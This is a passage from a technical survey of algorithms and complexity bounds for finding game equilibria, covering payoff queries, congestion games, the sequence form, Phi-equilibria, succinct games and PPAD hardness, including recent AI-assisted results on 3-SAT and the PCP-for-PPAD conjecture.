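| Stage 2, lower | 3.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Stage 3, upper | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Stage 3, lower | 4.4 | 5.0 | 9.4 |

The best route so far is ULU, with a total of 10.7 minutes. After the random additions, ULU totals 18.7 minutes and LLU totals 18.0, so the driver takes LLU. Six random numbers have perturbed all eight routes, and with 100 stages, 200 would perturb all 2^100.

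To see why so few random numbers are enough, let a be the largest possible addition. The perturbed totals of the 2n roads form a random point in a cube with sides of length a. Another day's traffic shifts this cube by at most 1 in each direction, so the old and new cubes overlap except for at most a fraction 2n/a of their volume. Knowing today's times in advance would therefore change the driver's choice with probability at most 2n/a, and a different route saves her at most n minutes. The additions themselves mislead her by at most 2na minutes over the whole period. Her regret after T days is at most

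2n²T/a + 2na,

which is smallest at a = √(nT), where it equals 4n√(nT). For n = 100, her average regret falls to 10% of the longest possible trip after 160,000 days. Separate random numbers for all 2^100 routes would achieve this in about 28,000 days, but she could never draw them all. In a zero-sum game against someone who delays one road each day, she can use this method while the opponent runs multiplicative weights over the 2n roads. Their average strategies then approach an equilibrium.

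Kalai and Vempala also describe a lazy version that has the same expected cost each day but runs the shortest-path program with probability at most 2n/a per day, or 5% in the example with 100 stages. It works only if the opponent doesn't react to the driver's choices.

A short list of road times doesn't always make the best route easy to compute. The length of a tour through a set of cities is also a sum over roads, but finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. In a game whose strategies are tours, an algorithm can learn all the payoffs with few queries and still need a very long time to compute a best response. Kalai and Vempala's method is fast only if there is a fast algorithm for computing a best response.

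### Several drivers on the same roads

In a congestion game, the travel time on a road depends on how many drivers use it. In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing, Goldberg and Savani show that p · E payoff queries are enough to find an exact Nash equilibrium when p drivers share an origin and destination and the network has E roads and no directed cycles. Ten drivers on the network with 100 stages and 200 roads have 2^1000 combinations of routes, but the algorithm needs at most 2,000 queries.

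A query returns only each driver's total time, which does not determine how long each road takes. If both roads in one stage take a minute longer and both roads in the next take a minute less, every route takes as long as before. The algorithm therefore looks for any set of road times that gives the right total for every route.

Suppose there are two stages, with roads a and b in the first and c and d in the second. A lone driver needs 3, 5, 2 and 6 minutes for a, b, c and d, but the algorithm isn't given these times. It finds that the route ac takes 5 minutes and bc takes 7, so b is 2 minutes slower than a. It sets a to 0 and b to 2. Since ac takes 5 minutes and ad takes 9, it sets c to 5 and d to 9. These times are wrong for the individual roads, but they correctly predict that bd takes 11 minutes.

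Next, the algorithm sends two drivers along a, then one onto c and the other onto d. If a takes 4 minutes when two drivers share it, the driver on c reports 6 minutes. The algorithm subtracts the 5 it recorded for a single driver on c and records 1 for two drivers on a. It repeats this for every road, then for three drivers, four drivers and so on, using one query for each road and each number of drivers. If all routes from a junction share a later road, the drivers can't split up completely, so the algorithm first measures the shared road by sending one driver there a different way. Once it has all the times, an existing method computes an equilibrium without further queries.

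The algorithm assumes that some drivers can stay at home during a query. If the network is a set of parallel roads, this assumption is unnecessary, and the algorithm doesn't need to learn all p · E travel times. With a million drivers and 100 roads, there are 10^8 travel times, but the bound on the number of queries is only about 400, ignoring constants.

Hart and Nisan's adversary for correlated equilibria can choose the payoffs at each strategy profile almost independently, so it can keep the equilibrium among profiles the algorithm hasn't queried. In a congestion game, every answer constrains the payoffs at a huge number of other profiles, and p · E suitable answers determine all the payoffs.

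### Move probabilities instead of plans

In a simple poker game, each of two players receives one of 13 card ranks. The first player bets or passes. If she passes and the second player bets, she must call or fold. She has three plans for each rank, so she has 3^13 = 1,594,323 pure strategies. For each rank, the second player chooses how to answer a pass and how to answer a bet, so he has 4^13, or about 67 million, pure strategies. The payoff table has about 10^14 entries.

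The sequence form describes a mixed strategy by one number for each sequence of a player's own moves. For each of the first player's ranks, these numbers satisfy

- x(bet) + x(pass) = 1,
- x(pass, call) + x(pass, fold) = x(pass).

If x(pass) = 0.6 and x(pass, call) = 0.15, she passes 60% of the time and calls a quarter of the bets that follow. Describing her strategy for all 13 ranks takes 52 numbers, compared with 1.6 million probabilities for complete plans.

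The probability that the game ends in a particular way is the probability of the deal, times the first player's number for her moves, times the second player's number for his. Her expected payoff is therefore linear in her 52 numbers when his strategy is fixed, and linear in his when hers is fixed. Let r(h, a) be the contribution to her expected payoff if the second player makes move a in situation h, where h is his rank together with her first move. It is a linear function of her numbers x. Her best guaranteed payoff is the solution of the linear program

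maximise Σ q(h) subject to q(h) ≤ r(h, a) for every h and a,

together with the equations for x and the condition that all the x's are nonnegative. The second player has 26 situations with two moves each, so the program has 78 unknowns, 26 equations and 52 inequalities besides the nonnegativity conditions. If he could move more than once, the inequalities for his earlier situations would also contain the q's of later ones. Daphne Koller and colleagues described a polynomial-time method based on linear programming in 1994, according to *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. It works for two-player zero-sum games in which players remember their own earlier moves and what they knew.

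The sequence form also limits the number of queries needed. Its equations leave 26 of each player's 52 numbers free, so 27² = 729 payoff queries determine the whole table, by the same reasoning as for the driver and her opponent.

The linear program is polynomial in the size of the game tree, so it does not make every game with a short description easy. Neither Hazan and Koren's hill nor the bigger-number game fits in a tree with polynomially many endings. The hill can be written as a tree in which both players secretly write down n bits, but that tree has 4^n endings because the payoff depends on both complete strings. The tree for the bigger-number game also has exponentially many endings, even though a referee needs very little memory to run the game.

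### Opponents who cannot choose their moves precisely

In Hazan and Koren's game with √N hidden blocks, the opponent works through the blocks in order, so he can always defeat the strategy that the oracle has just returned. If he instead picks a block at random in every round, the oracle's answer after t rounds works against all the blocks he has picked so far, and it fails in the next round only if he picks a later block than any before. This happens with probability at most 1/(t + 1), which is 1% after 99 rounds.

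*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies σ-smooth opponents, who draw each move from a distribution of their choice in which no move is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. If the reference distribution is uniform, an opponent with σ = 1 must choose uniformly at random, while one with σ = 0.01 can concentrate on any 1% of the moves.

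Their algorithm makes one best-response call per round. It draws moves from the reference distribution, gives them random weights and adds them to the history that it submits to the oracle. When every payoff is 0 or 1, its average regret falls below ε after about

d/(σε²)

rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of opposing moves on which the player's strategies can produce every pattern of wins and losses. It is at most log₂ N, so for N = 2^100, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives at most a million rounds.

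This method fails when σ is exponentially small. Block and colleagues prove that any algorithm that commits to a strategy before seeing the opponent's move needs time of order σ^(−1/2) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, even with an exact oracle. If the opponent has N moves and the reference distribution is uniform, σ = 1/N does not restrict the opponent at all, and the bound is again of order √N. With unlimited computation, the number of rounds would grow only with log(1/σ).

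Smoothness is a strong assumption for equilibria because it changes the game. It may prevent an opponent from playing a single move even when that is the opponent's best strategy, so the result is an equilibrium only among the strategies the restriction permits.

### Games without long staircases

Some games are easy to solve with a best-response oracle even when the opponent can choose any move. In matching pennies with k-bit strings, the guesser's payoff table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Its Littlestone dimension is 1 for every k, because a learner who predicts 0 until the first 1 appears makes at most one mistake, which reveals the string. Double oracle finds an approximate equilibrium of this game quickly, however long the strings are.

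The bigger-number game has just as many strategies, but its table is a staircase. With the rows and columns in order, each row beats every column before it and loses to every column after it. Hazan and Koren's hill contains a staircase with on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, one for each corner on the path. On a staircase with L steps, an opponent can force a learner to make about log₂ L mistakes, because half of the remaining steps can stay possible after each mistake. A small Littlestone dimension therefore rules out long staircases and the slow climbs that make these games hard.

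Assos and colleagues use this to bound how long their version of double oracle runs. The players take turns, and each adds new strategies only if they improve the small game's value for that player by an amount of order ε. Each turn produces a mixed strategy that does well against all the opponent's existing strategies but worse against the opponent's next addition. A long run would therefore create a long staircase of these mixed strategies, but Assos and colleagues show that the Littlestone dimension and ε limit the staircase's length.

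A game with small Littlestone dimension can still require many payoff queries. The game with one good row among N has dimension 1, since every row either always wins or always loses, yet finding the good row takes order N payoff queries.

### Protecting against fewer deviations

An algorithm can also look for a kind of equilibrium that is easier to compute. Suppose a mediator recommends a strategy x, written as a short vector of d numbers. A deviation is a function φ that replaces x with another valid strategy φ(x). An equilibrium against a set of deviations is a distribution from which no player gains by using a deviation in the set. The set of constant functions gives coarse correlated equilibria, and the set of all functions gives correlated equilibria.

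The first player in the poker game has d = 52. The table shows how quickly the number of coefficients in a deviation grows. The last two columns give results for general extensive-form games, where the number of terminal nodes replaces n.

| Deviations | Example | Coefficients | Can an algorithm find an equilibrium in time polynomial in log(1/ε)? | Can a player learn in a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε? |
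|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | always bet | 52 | yes | yes |
| Linear | bet with a queen if told to bet with a king | 2,756 | yes | yes |
| Quadratic | bet with a queen if told to bet with both a king and a jack | 74,412 | yes | yes |
| All | any rule | about 83 million | open | no |

Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024) proved the results for linear deviations in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*. Their method also works for games in which each player chooses a point in an arbitrary convex set and payoffs are linear in each player's choice. The algorithm needs only an oracle that checks whether a point belongs to the set.

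To make a deviation φ unprofitable, such algorithms usually look for a strategy that φ leaves unchanged. If φ(x) = Mx + b, this means solving the linear equations x = Mx + b, which cannot encode a hidden path. But the algorithm also has to recognise which functions φ map every valid strategy to a valid one, and Daskalakis and colleagues show that this can be intractable. Their algorithm avoids this check by solving for the fixed point first. If the fixed point is a valid strategy, the algorithm can use it whether or not φ is a valid deviation. If φ has no fixed point in the strategy set, Brouwer's theorem implies that φ is not a valid deviation, and the algorithm can exclude it along with a region of similar functions.

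For nonlinear deviations, finding a fixed point can take exponentially many evaluations. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, instead look for a distribution over strategies whose average φ leaves unchanged:

E[φ(x)] = E[x].

When payoffs are linear, it is enough that φ leaves the player's average strategy unchanged, because the expected gain from φ depends only on the difference between the averages before and after φ is applied. For φ(x) = 1 − x² on the interval from 0 to 1, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability works, because φ swaps the two and the average stays at 1/2.

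In d dimensions, the algorithm finds such a distribution by testing directions. For each direction v, it takes the valid strategy x furthest in that direction. Since φ(x) is also a valid strategy, it can't lie further in direction v than x. In the example, the two directions give the points 1 and 0, which φ moves by −1 and +1, so equal weights cancel the moves. In general, the ellipsoid method chooses directions until some weighted average of the moves is close to zero. The algorithm doesn't have to follow a hidden path, and it takes time polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

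If k coefficients are enough to describe any deviation in the set, Zhang and colleagues find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in k, log(1/ε) and the number of players. A player can also learn to avoid regret against these deviations in a number of rounds polynomial in k and 1/ε. Some growth with k is unavoidable, because for some sets of deviations an adversary can keep average regret at ε or more for

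min{√k/4, exp(Ω(ε^(−1/6)))}

rounds. For polynomial deviations of a fixed degree, k is polynomial in d. For arbitrary deviations it can be exponential, as it is for the plans of a card game.

When payoffs are curved, averages are no longer enough to determine expected payoffs. In the imitation game, a player's payoff depends on squared distances, so replacing 0 and 1 with their average can change the expected payoff. Anagnostides and colleagues still give an algorithm for games with a constant number of players and concave quadratic payoffs, which include the imitation game. It finds an equilibrium against k-dimensional deviations in time polynomial in d, k and log(1/ε). Finding a full correlated equilibrium with limited support in the same games is PPAD-hard, so the algorithm's efficiency depends on restricting the deviations.

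For general concave payoffs, Anagnostides and colleagues' algorithm takes time polynomial in 1/ε. Replacing 1/ε with log(1/ε) in this bound would be at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a function that brings all points closer together, even if each player has only one possible deviation. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a method by Chen, Li and Yannakakis that finds such fixed points with polynomially many queries but needs exponential time to choose each query.

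## What changes when the computer holds a full description of the game

A query bound applies to algorithms that can only query payoffs, but someone who wants to solve a game usually knows its rules. Suppose the rules are a short program that takes one n-bit strategy per player and returns the payoffs. Each run of this program is a payoff query, but an algorithm can also analyse the program's text.

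In the game with one good row among N = 2^n, the program can be a single line that contains the n bits of r and returns 1 if i = r and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that only runs this program needs at least 2N/3 − 1 runs, while one that reads it finds r at once. An algorithm that is fast for all short programs must therefore use the program's text, not just its outputs.

Even with a full description of the game, computing its value can be hard. Let F be a logical formula in n variables, and let the payoff of row i be 1 if the i-th assignment of true and false makes F true, and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is 1 if some assignment satisfies F and 0 if none does. Estimating the value with an error below 1/2 is therefore as hard as deciding whether F is satisfiable, which is NP-complete.

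Even so, an algorithm that analyses the formula can be faster than one that only evaluates it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that solves the problem in 2^o(n) time when each clause of F contains three variables, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. Some of these formulas have a single satisfying assignment, which could be any of the 2^n, so an algorithm that only evaluates them still needs on the order of 2^n evaluations. The advantage has no practical use so far. OpenAI had announced a similar algorithm a day earlier, and Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

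### Few queries for games with short descriptions

In games with many players and few strategies each, a short description greatly reduces the number of payoff queries needed. Rubinstein reports that soon after Babichenko's exponential bound, Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth proved that polynomially many payoff queries are enough to find an ε-Nash equilibrium in any family of games with a concise representation.

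The idea is to treat the unknown game as one of a list of candidates and to make queries that eliminate many of them. A simple version works for n players with m strategies each. If D bits describe the game, there are at most 2^D candidates, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For every player and profile, take the median payoff among the remaining candidates. These medians form a game, which has a Nash equilibrium. Compute one.
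2. For each player and each strategy, draw some profiles in which the player uses that strategy and the others follow the equilibrium. Query the true payoffs there.
3. If every answer equals the median, output the equilibrium. Otherwise discard the candidates that disagree with the answers, and start again.

An answer that differs from the median eliminates at least half of the candidates. For example, if the true payoff is above the median, every candidate at or below the median is wrong. Such an elimination can happen at most D times. If all the answers equal the medians, the true payoffs probably differ from the medians on at most a fraction ε/2 of the profiles that step 2 draws from. Each expected payoff is then within ε/2 of its value in the median game, so no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

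For 300 players with two strategies each, D = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, 405 draws per player and strategy are enough. The total is at most 2.4 × 10^9 queries, although the game has 2 × 10^90 profiles. Babichenko's bound does not contradict this, because his hard games contain a random path with exponentially many steps, and describing such a path takes exponentially many bits.

The result does not extend to two players with 2^n strategies each, at least for payoff queries. Step 2 tests every strategy separately, and no better test can avoid exponentially many queries, because the game with one good row can be described in about n bits and still requires on the order of 2^n payoff queries.

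A best-response oracle solves this problem. In step 1, the algorithm can choose an ε-Nash equilibrium of the median game in which each player mixes over a list of k strategies, with k of order n/ε². It then checks the two lists in the true game with two oracle calls and k² + 2k payoff queries. If all the payoffs equal the medians, neither best response gains more than ε, because no strategy gains more than ε in the median game. Otherwise, the queries rule out at least half of the candidates. The total number of queries is polynomial in n, D and 1/ε. Hazan and Koren's √N bound doesn't apply to such games, because their hill also takes exponentially many bits to describe.

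For these classes of games, the obstacle is therefore computing time. The algorithm makes few queries, but between them it has to go through up to 2^D candidates and solve a game with exponentially many payoffs. An algorithm that is given the program can skip the queries, but it still has to find the equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games given by a circuit

Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues study this computing time for two-player zero-sum games in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*. A Boolean circuit C, a program made only of logic gates, gives the amount C(i, j) that the row player pays the column player.

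Computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either, and this conclusion does not depend on any conjecture.

The proof starts from a large circuit of AND and OR gates with fixed inputs. The column player has two strategies for each of the circuit's W wires, "this wire is true" and "this wire is false". The row player's strategies win when the column player breaks the circuit's rules. One of them wins, for instance, if the column player calls the output of an AND gate true more often than one of the gate's inputs. If the circuit's final output is true, the column player can avoid any loss by picking a random wire and naming its correct value. If the final output is false, every strategy that calls it true breaks some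 rule and loses.

A short program can describe a circuit with 2^n wires that carries out an exponentially long computation, and the value of the game then shows the result. But the column player picks each wire with probability 1/W, so the expected penalty for breaking a rule is very small. The value is always within 1/W of zero, and an estimate with a larger error can fail to distinguish one result from another.

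Approximating the value is easier than computing it exactly. Fortnow and colleagues ask whether the value is at least u + 1/k or at most u − 1/k, and accept either answer if the value lies in between. They prove that this problem is complete for the class promise-S₂ᵖ. Each problem in this class can be described as a contest between two advocates, who each write a document of polynomial length without seeing the other's. A fast referee then reads both. If the correct answer is yes, the first advocate has a document that wins whatever the second writes, and if it is no, the second has one that wins whatever the first writes. "Promise" means that the referee only has to be right on inputs where one of these two cases holds.

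Every contest of this kind is a zero-sum game given by a circuit, with the documents as strategies and a value of 1 or 0. Conversely, the advocates can settle the question about u by submitting two lists of strategies, one for the column player and one for the row player. The referee averages the payoffs over the two lists. If the value is at least u + 1/k, then by the sampling argument of Lipton and colleagues, the column player has a list of polynomial length that averages more than u against every row, and so against every list of rows.

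### Drawing from 2^n weights with an NP oracle

Fortnow and colleagues also give a randomised algorithm that finds approximately optimal strategies in polynomial time using an NP oracle, which answers any question of the form "is there a short string that passes this fast test?" The algorithm occasionally reports failure, but it never outputs a wrong answer.

The row player uses multiplicative weights, and the column player responds to her current mix. A list of the columns played so far determines all her weights, so the only difficulty is drawing a row with the right probability. The algorithm gives each row a number of tickets proportional to its weight. If a row's weight halves with every loss, then after three rounds a row with no losses has eight tickets, and rows with one, two and three losses have four, two and one respectively.

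A fast test can check whether a given ticket exists, because it only evaluates the circuit on one row and the columns in the list. A method by Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Erez Petrank uses an NP oracle to draw uniformly from all strings that pass such a test. Drawing a ticket this way gives every row the correct probability. The NP oracle can also find the column player's best response to a sample of rows, one bit at a time. With exact best responses, 9 ln N/ε² rounds are enough, or about 62,000 for N = 2^100 and ε = 0.1.

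An NP oracle can do this because the questions put to it include the circuit. For example, it can answer whether any of the 2^99 rows whose first bit is 1 has lost fewer than ten times. A best-response oracle doesn't answer such questions.

If P = NP, an ordinary computer could replace the oracle and approximate the value in polynomial time, but computing the exact value would still take longer. Approximating the value to within a constant factor also seems harder than approximating it to within a fixed additive error. In matching pennies with 100-bit strings, the guesser's value is 2^(−100), so an estimate of 0 is close enough if the error may be 0.01, but not if the estimate must be within a factor of two. Fortnow and colleagues show that the constant-factor problem can be solved with polynomial memory, but is not in promise-S₂ᵖ unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity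 classes above NP, collapses to its second level.

### A hidden path with a short program

Finding an equilibrium in general games can be hard even when best responses are easy to compute, as they are in the imitation game. The query bound for that game relies on a random path, which no short program can generate.

Rubinstein instead uses a path described by two short programs. For any n-bit string, one program gives the next string on its path and the other gives the previous one. The string of all zeros starts a path, and the task is to find any other place where a path starts or ends. This is the standard PPAD-complete problem. Following the path from the start always leads to an answer but may take about 2^n steps, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead by examining the programs' text.

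Rubinstein uses these paths to build a continuous map and a game with two groups of players, as Babichenko does. When the payoffs are given as a circuit, finding a well-supported 10^(−8)-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games with many players and about 10,000 strategies per player. All of these games have pure equilibria. Goldberg and Roth's theorem also covers them, so an algorithm with unlimited computing power needs only polynomially many payoff queries.

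### Trying every short list

When N is small enough to write down the whole payoff table, there is a simple algorithm for approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proposed it in 2003. Since some ε-Nash equilibrium uses only lists of order log N/ε² strategies, the algorithm tries every pair of such lists and checks each one. This takes

N^O(log N/ε²)

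steps. For constant ε the running time is quasi-polynomial, which is more than any fixed power of N but far less than 2^N. It is still impractical. For N = 100 and ε = 0.1, lists of about 1,200 strategies are enough, which gives roughly 10^4,800 pairs.

With N = 2^n, the formula becomes 2^O(n²/ε²). Reading the table takes only on the order of 2^(2n) steps, so for large n the search takes nearly all of the time. If the game is given as a program instead of a table, the same search works with a similar running-time bound, and it needs only polynomial memory when ε is constant.

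Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, shows that this search is close to the best possible under two conjectures about PPAD. He obtained the results with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. For every constant c > 0, no algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of every N × N game in time

N^((log N/ε²)^(1−c)),

where ε goes to zero slowly as N grows and stays well above 1/√N. With N = 2^n, this is 2^(n · (n/ε²)^(1−c)). For constant ε, Rubinstein had already proved in 2016 that the exponent of N must be nearly log N. For smaller ε, earlier methods gave an exponent of only about log N/ε.

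The proof starts from a problem with m unknown numbers on each side, each interacting with only a few on the other side. In the older construction, each player names a block of t numbers and gives each number a plus or minus sign. Two blocks share about t²/m interactions on average, so the informative payoffs shrink by this factor. An ε-Nash equilibrium then reveals the unknown numbers only if ε is below about t²/m.

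Golowich makes the blocks unequal. One player names t numbers and the other names h = m/t, which is much larger, and every pair of blocks shares at most a constant number of interactions. The second player chooses each block from about 2^t sign patterns, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, because allowing every pattern would give her 2^h choices per block. Mixtures of these patterns can represent any values for the block once those values are multiplied by about √(t/h) = t/√m. For m = 1,000,000 and t = 100, the payoffs shrink to about a tenth instead of a hundredth, ignoring constants.

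Up to logarithmic factors, a strategy's name has n = t bits and ε is about t/√m, so m is about n²/ε². The conjectures imply that the original problem takes time exponential in m, which gives the lower bound. The bound is also relevant to games given by programs, because a program of length roughly n²/ε² can compute the payoffs from the original problem's description, which has about m numbers. The time needed is then almost exponential in the program's length.

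### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

One of Golowich's two conjectures is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture of Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein. It concerns generalised circuits, in which every node has a value between 0 and 1 and every gate computes one node from at most two nodes. A gate may add, subtract, copy, scale or compare values, and the circuit may contain loops. For example, the gate that computes a node c may compare c itself with 1/2, and should output 1 if c is smaller and 0 if c is larger. If every gate has a tolerance of 0.01, including the one that supplies the constant 1/2, then c must be between 0.48 and 0.52.

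Finding values that satisfy every gate up to a small constant tolerance is PPAD-complete. Under the conjecture, the problem stays PPAD-hard even if the values may violate a small constant fraction of the gates. The conjecture's name comes from probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which a verifier can check by reading only a few random positions, much as a verifier here could check a few random gates.

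OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, dated 25 September 2026, in a collection of 722 manuscripts that came out in early October. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, compared the collection with three decades of progress in theoretical computer science. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that the proof covers the original, stronger form of the conjecture. The reduction in that form is quasilinear, so it enlarges a problem by little more than a constant factor. In their version of 17 November, Anagnostides and colleagues still state the result that depends on it conditionally, until human experts have verified the proof.

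Now that the conjecture is proved, their hardness result for correlated equilibria with linear payoffs and an error of ℓ^(−c) no longer needs an extra assumption. The same is true of several results outside large games. In the Hylland–Zeckhauser scheme, N people use artificial money to buy probability shares in N goods, such as dormitory rooms. Panageas and colleagues prove without the conjecture that finding equilibrium prices is PPAD-hard when the error is of order 1/N, and they use the conjecture to extend this to a constant error. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to reach a constant error. For games that move between states, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2026) uses the conjecture to extend one of its hardness results from inverse-polynomial to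 constant accuracy. These results still rule out fast algorithms only if PPAD problems are hard.

Golowich's lower bound needs a second conjecture, that PPAD-complete problems take nearly exponential time. This is called the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. A quasilinear reduction preserves such a bound almost completely, whereas a reduction that squared the size of the problem would weaken it from 2^m to 2^√m. If OpenAI's proof is right, Golowich's theorem depends only on ETH for PPAD.

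ETH for PPAD is a different conjecture from the ordinary ETH, which new algorithms for 3-SAT refuted in October 2026. Golowich also proved a lower bound for free games, where two cooperating players answer independent random questions without communicating. That theorem assumes the ordinary ETH, which is now known to be false.

The same algorithms limit how strong ETH for PPAD can be. In Golowich's version, the hard problem is to find an approximate equilibrium in a game with m players on each side, where each player has two strategies and at most three opponents. Rounding every player's probabilities to multiples of a small constant turns this problem into a 3-SAT formula with order m variables, which the new algorithms solve in 2^o(m) time. The exponent therefore can't be proportional to m. Golowich's conjecture allows the exponent to be smaller than m by a factor of a power of log m, so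 the conjecture fails only if the exponent for these formulas can be reduced by a larger factor.
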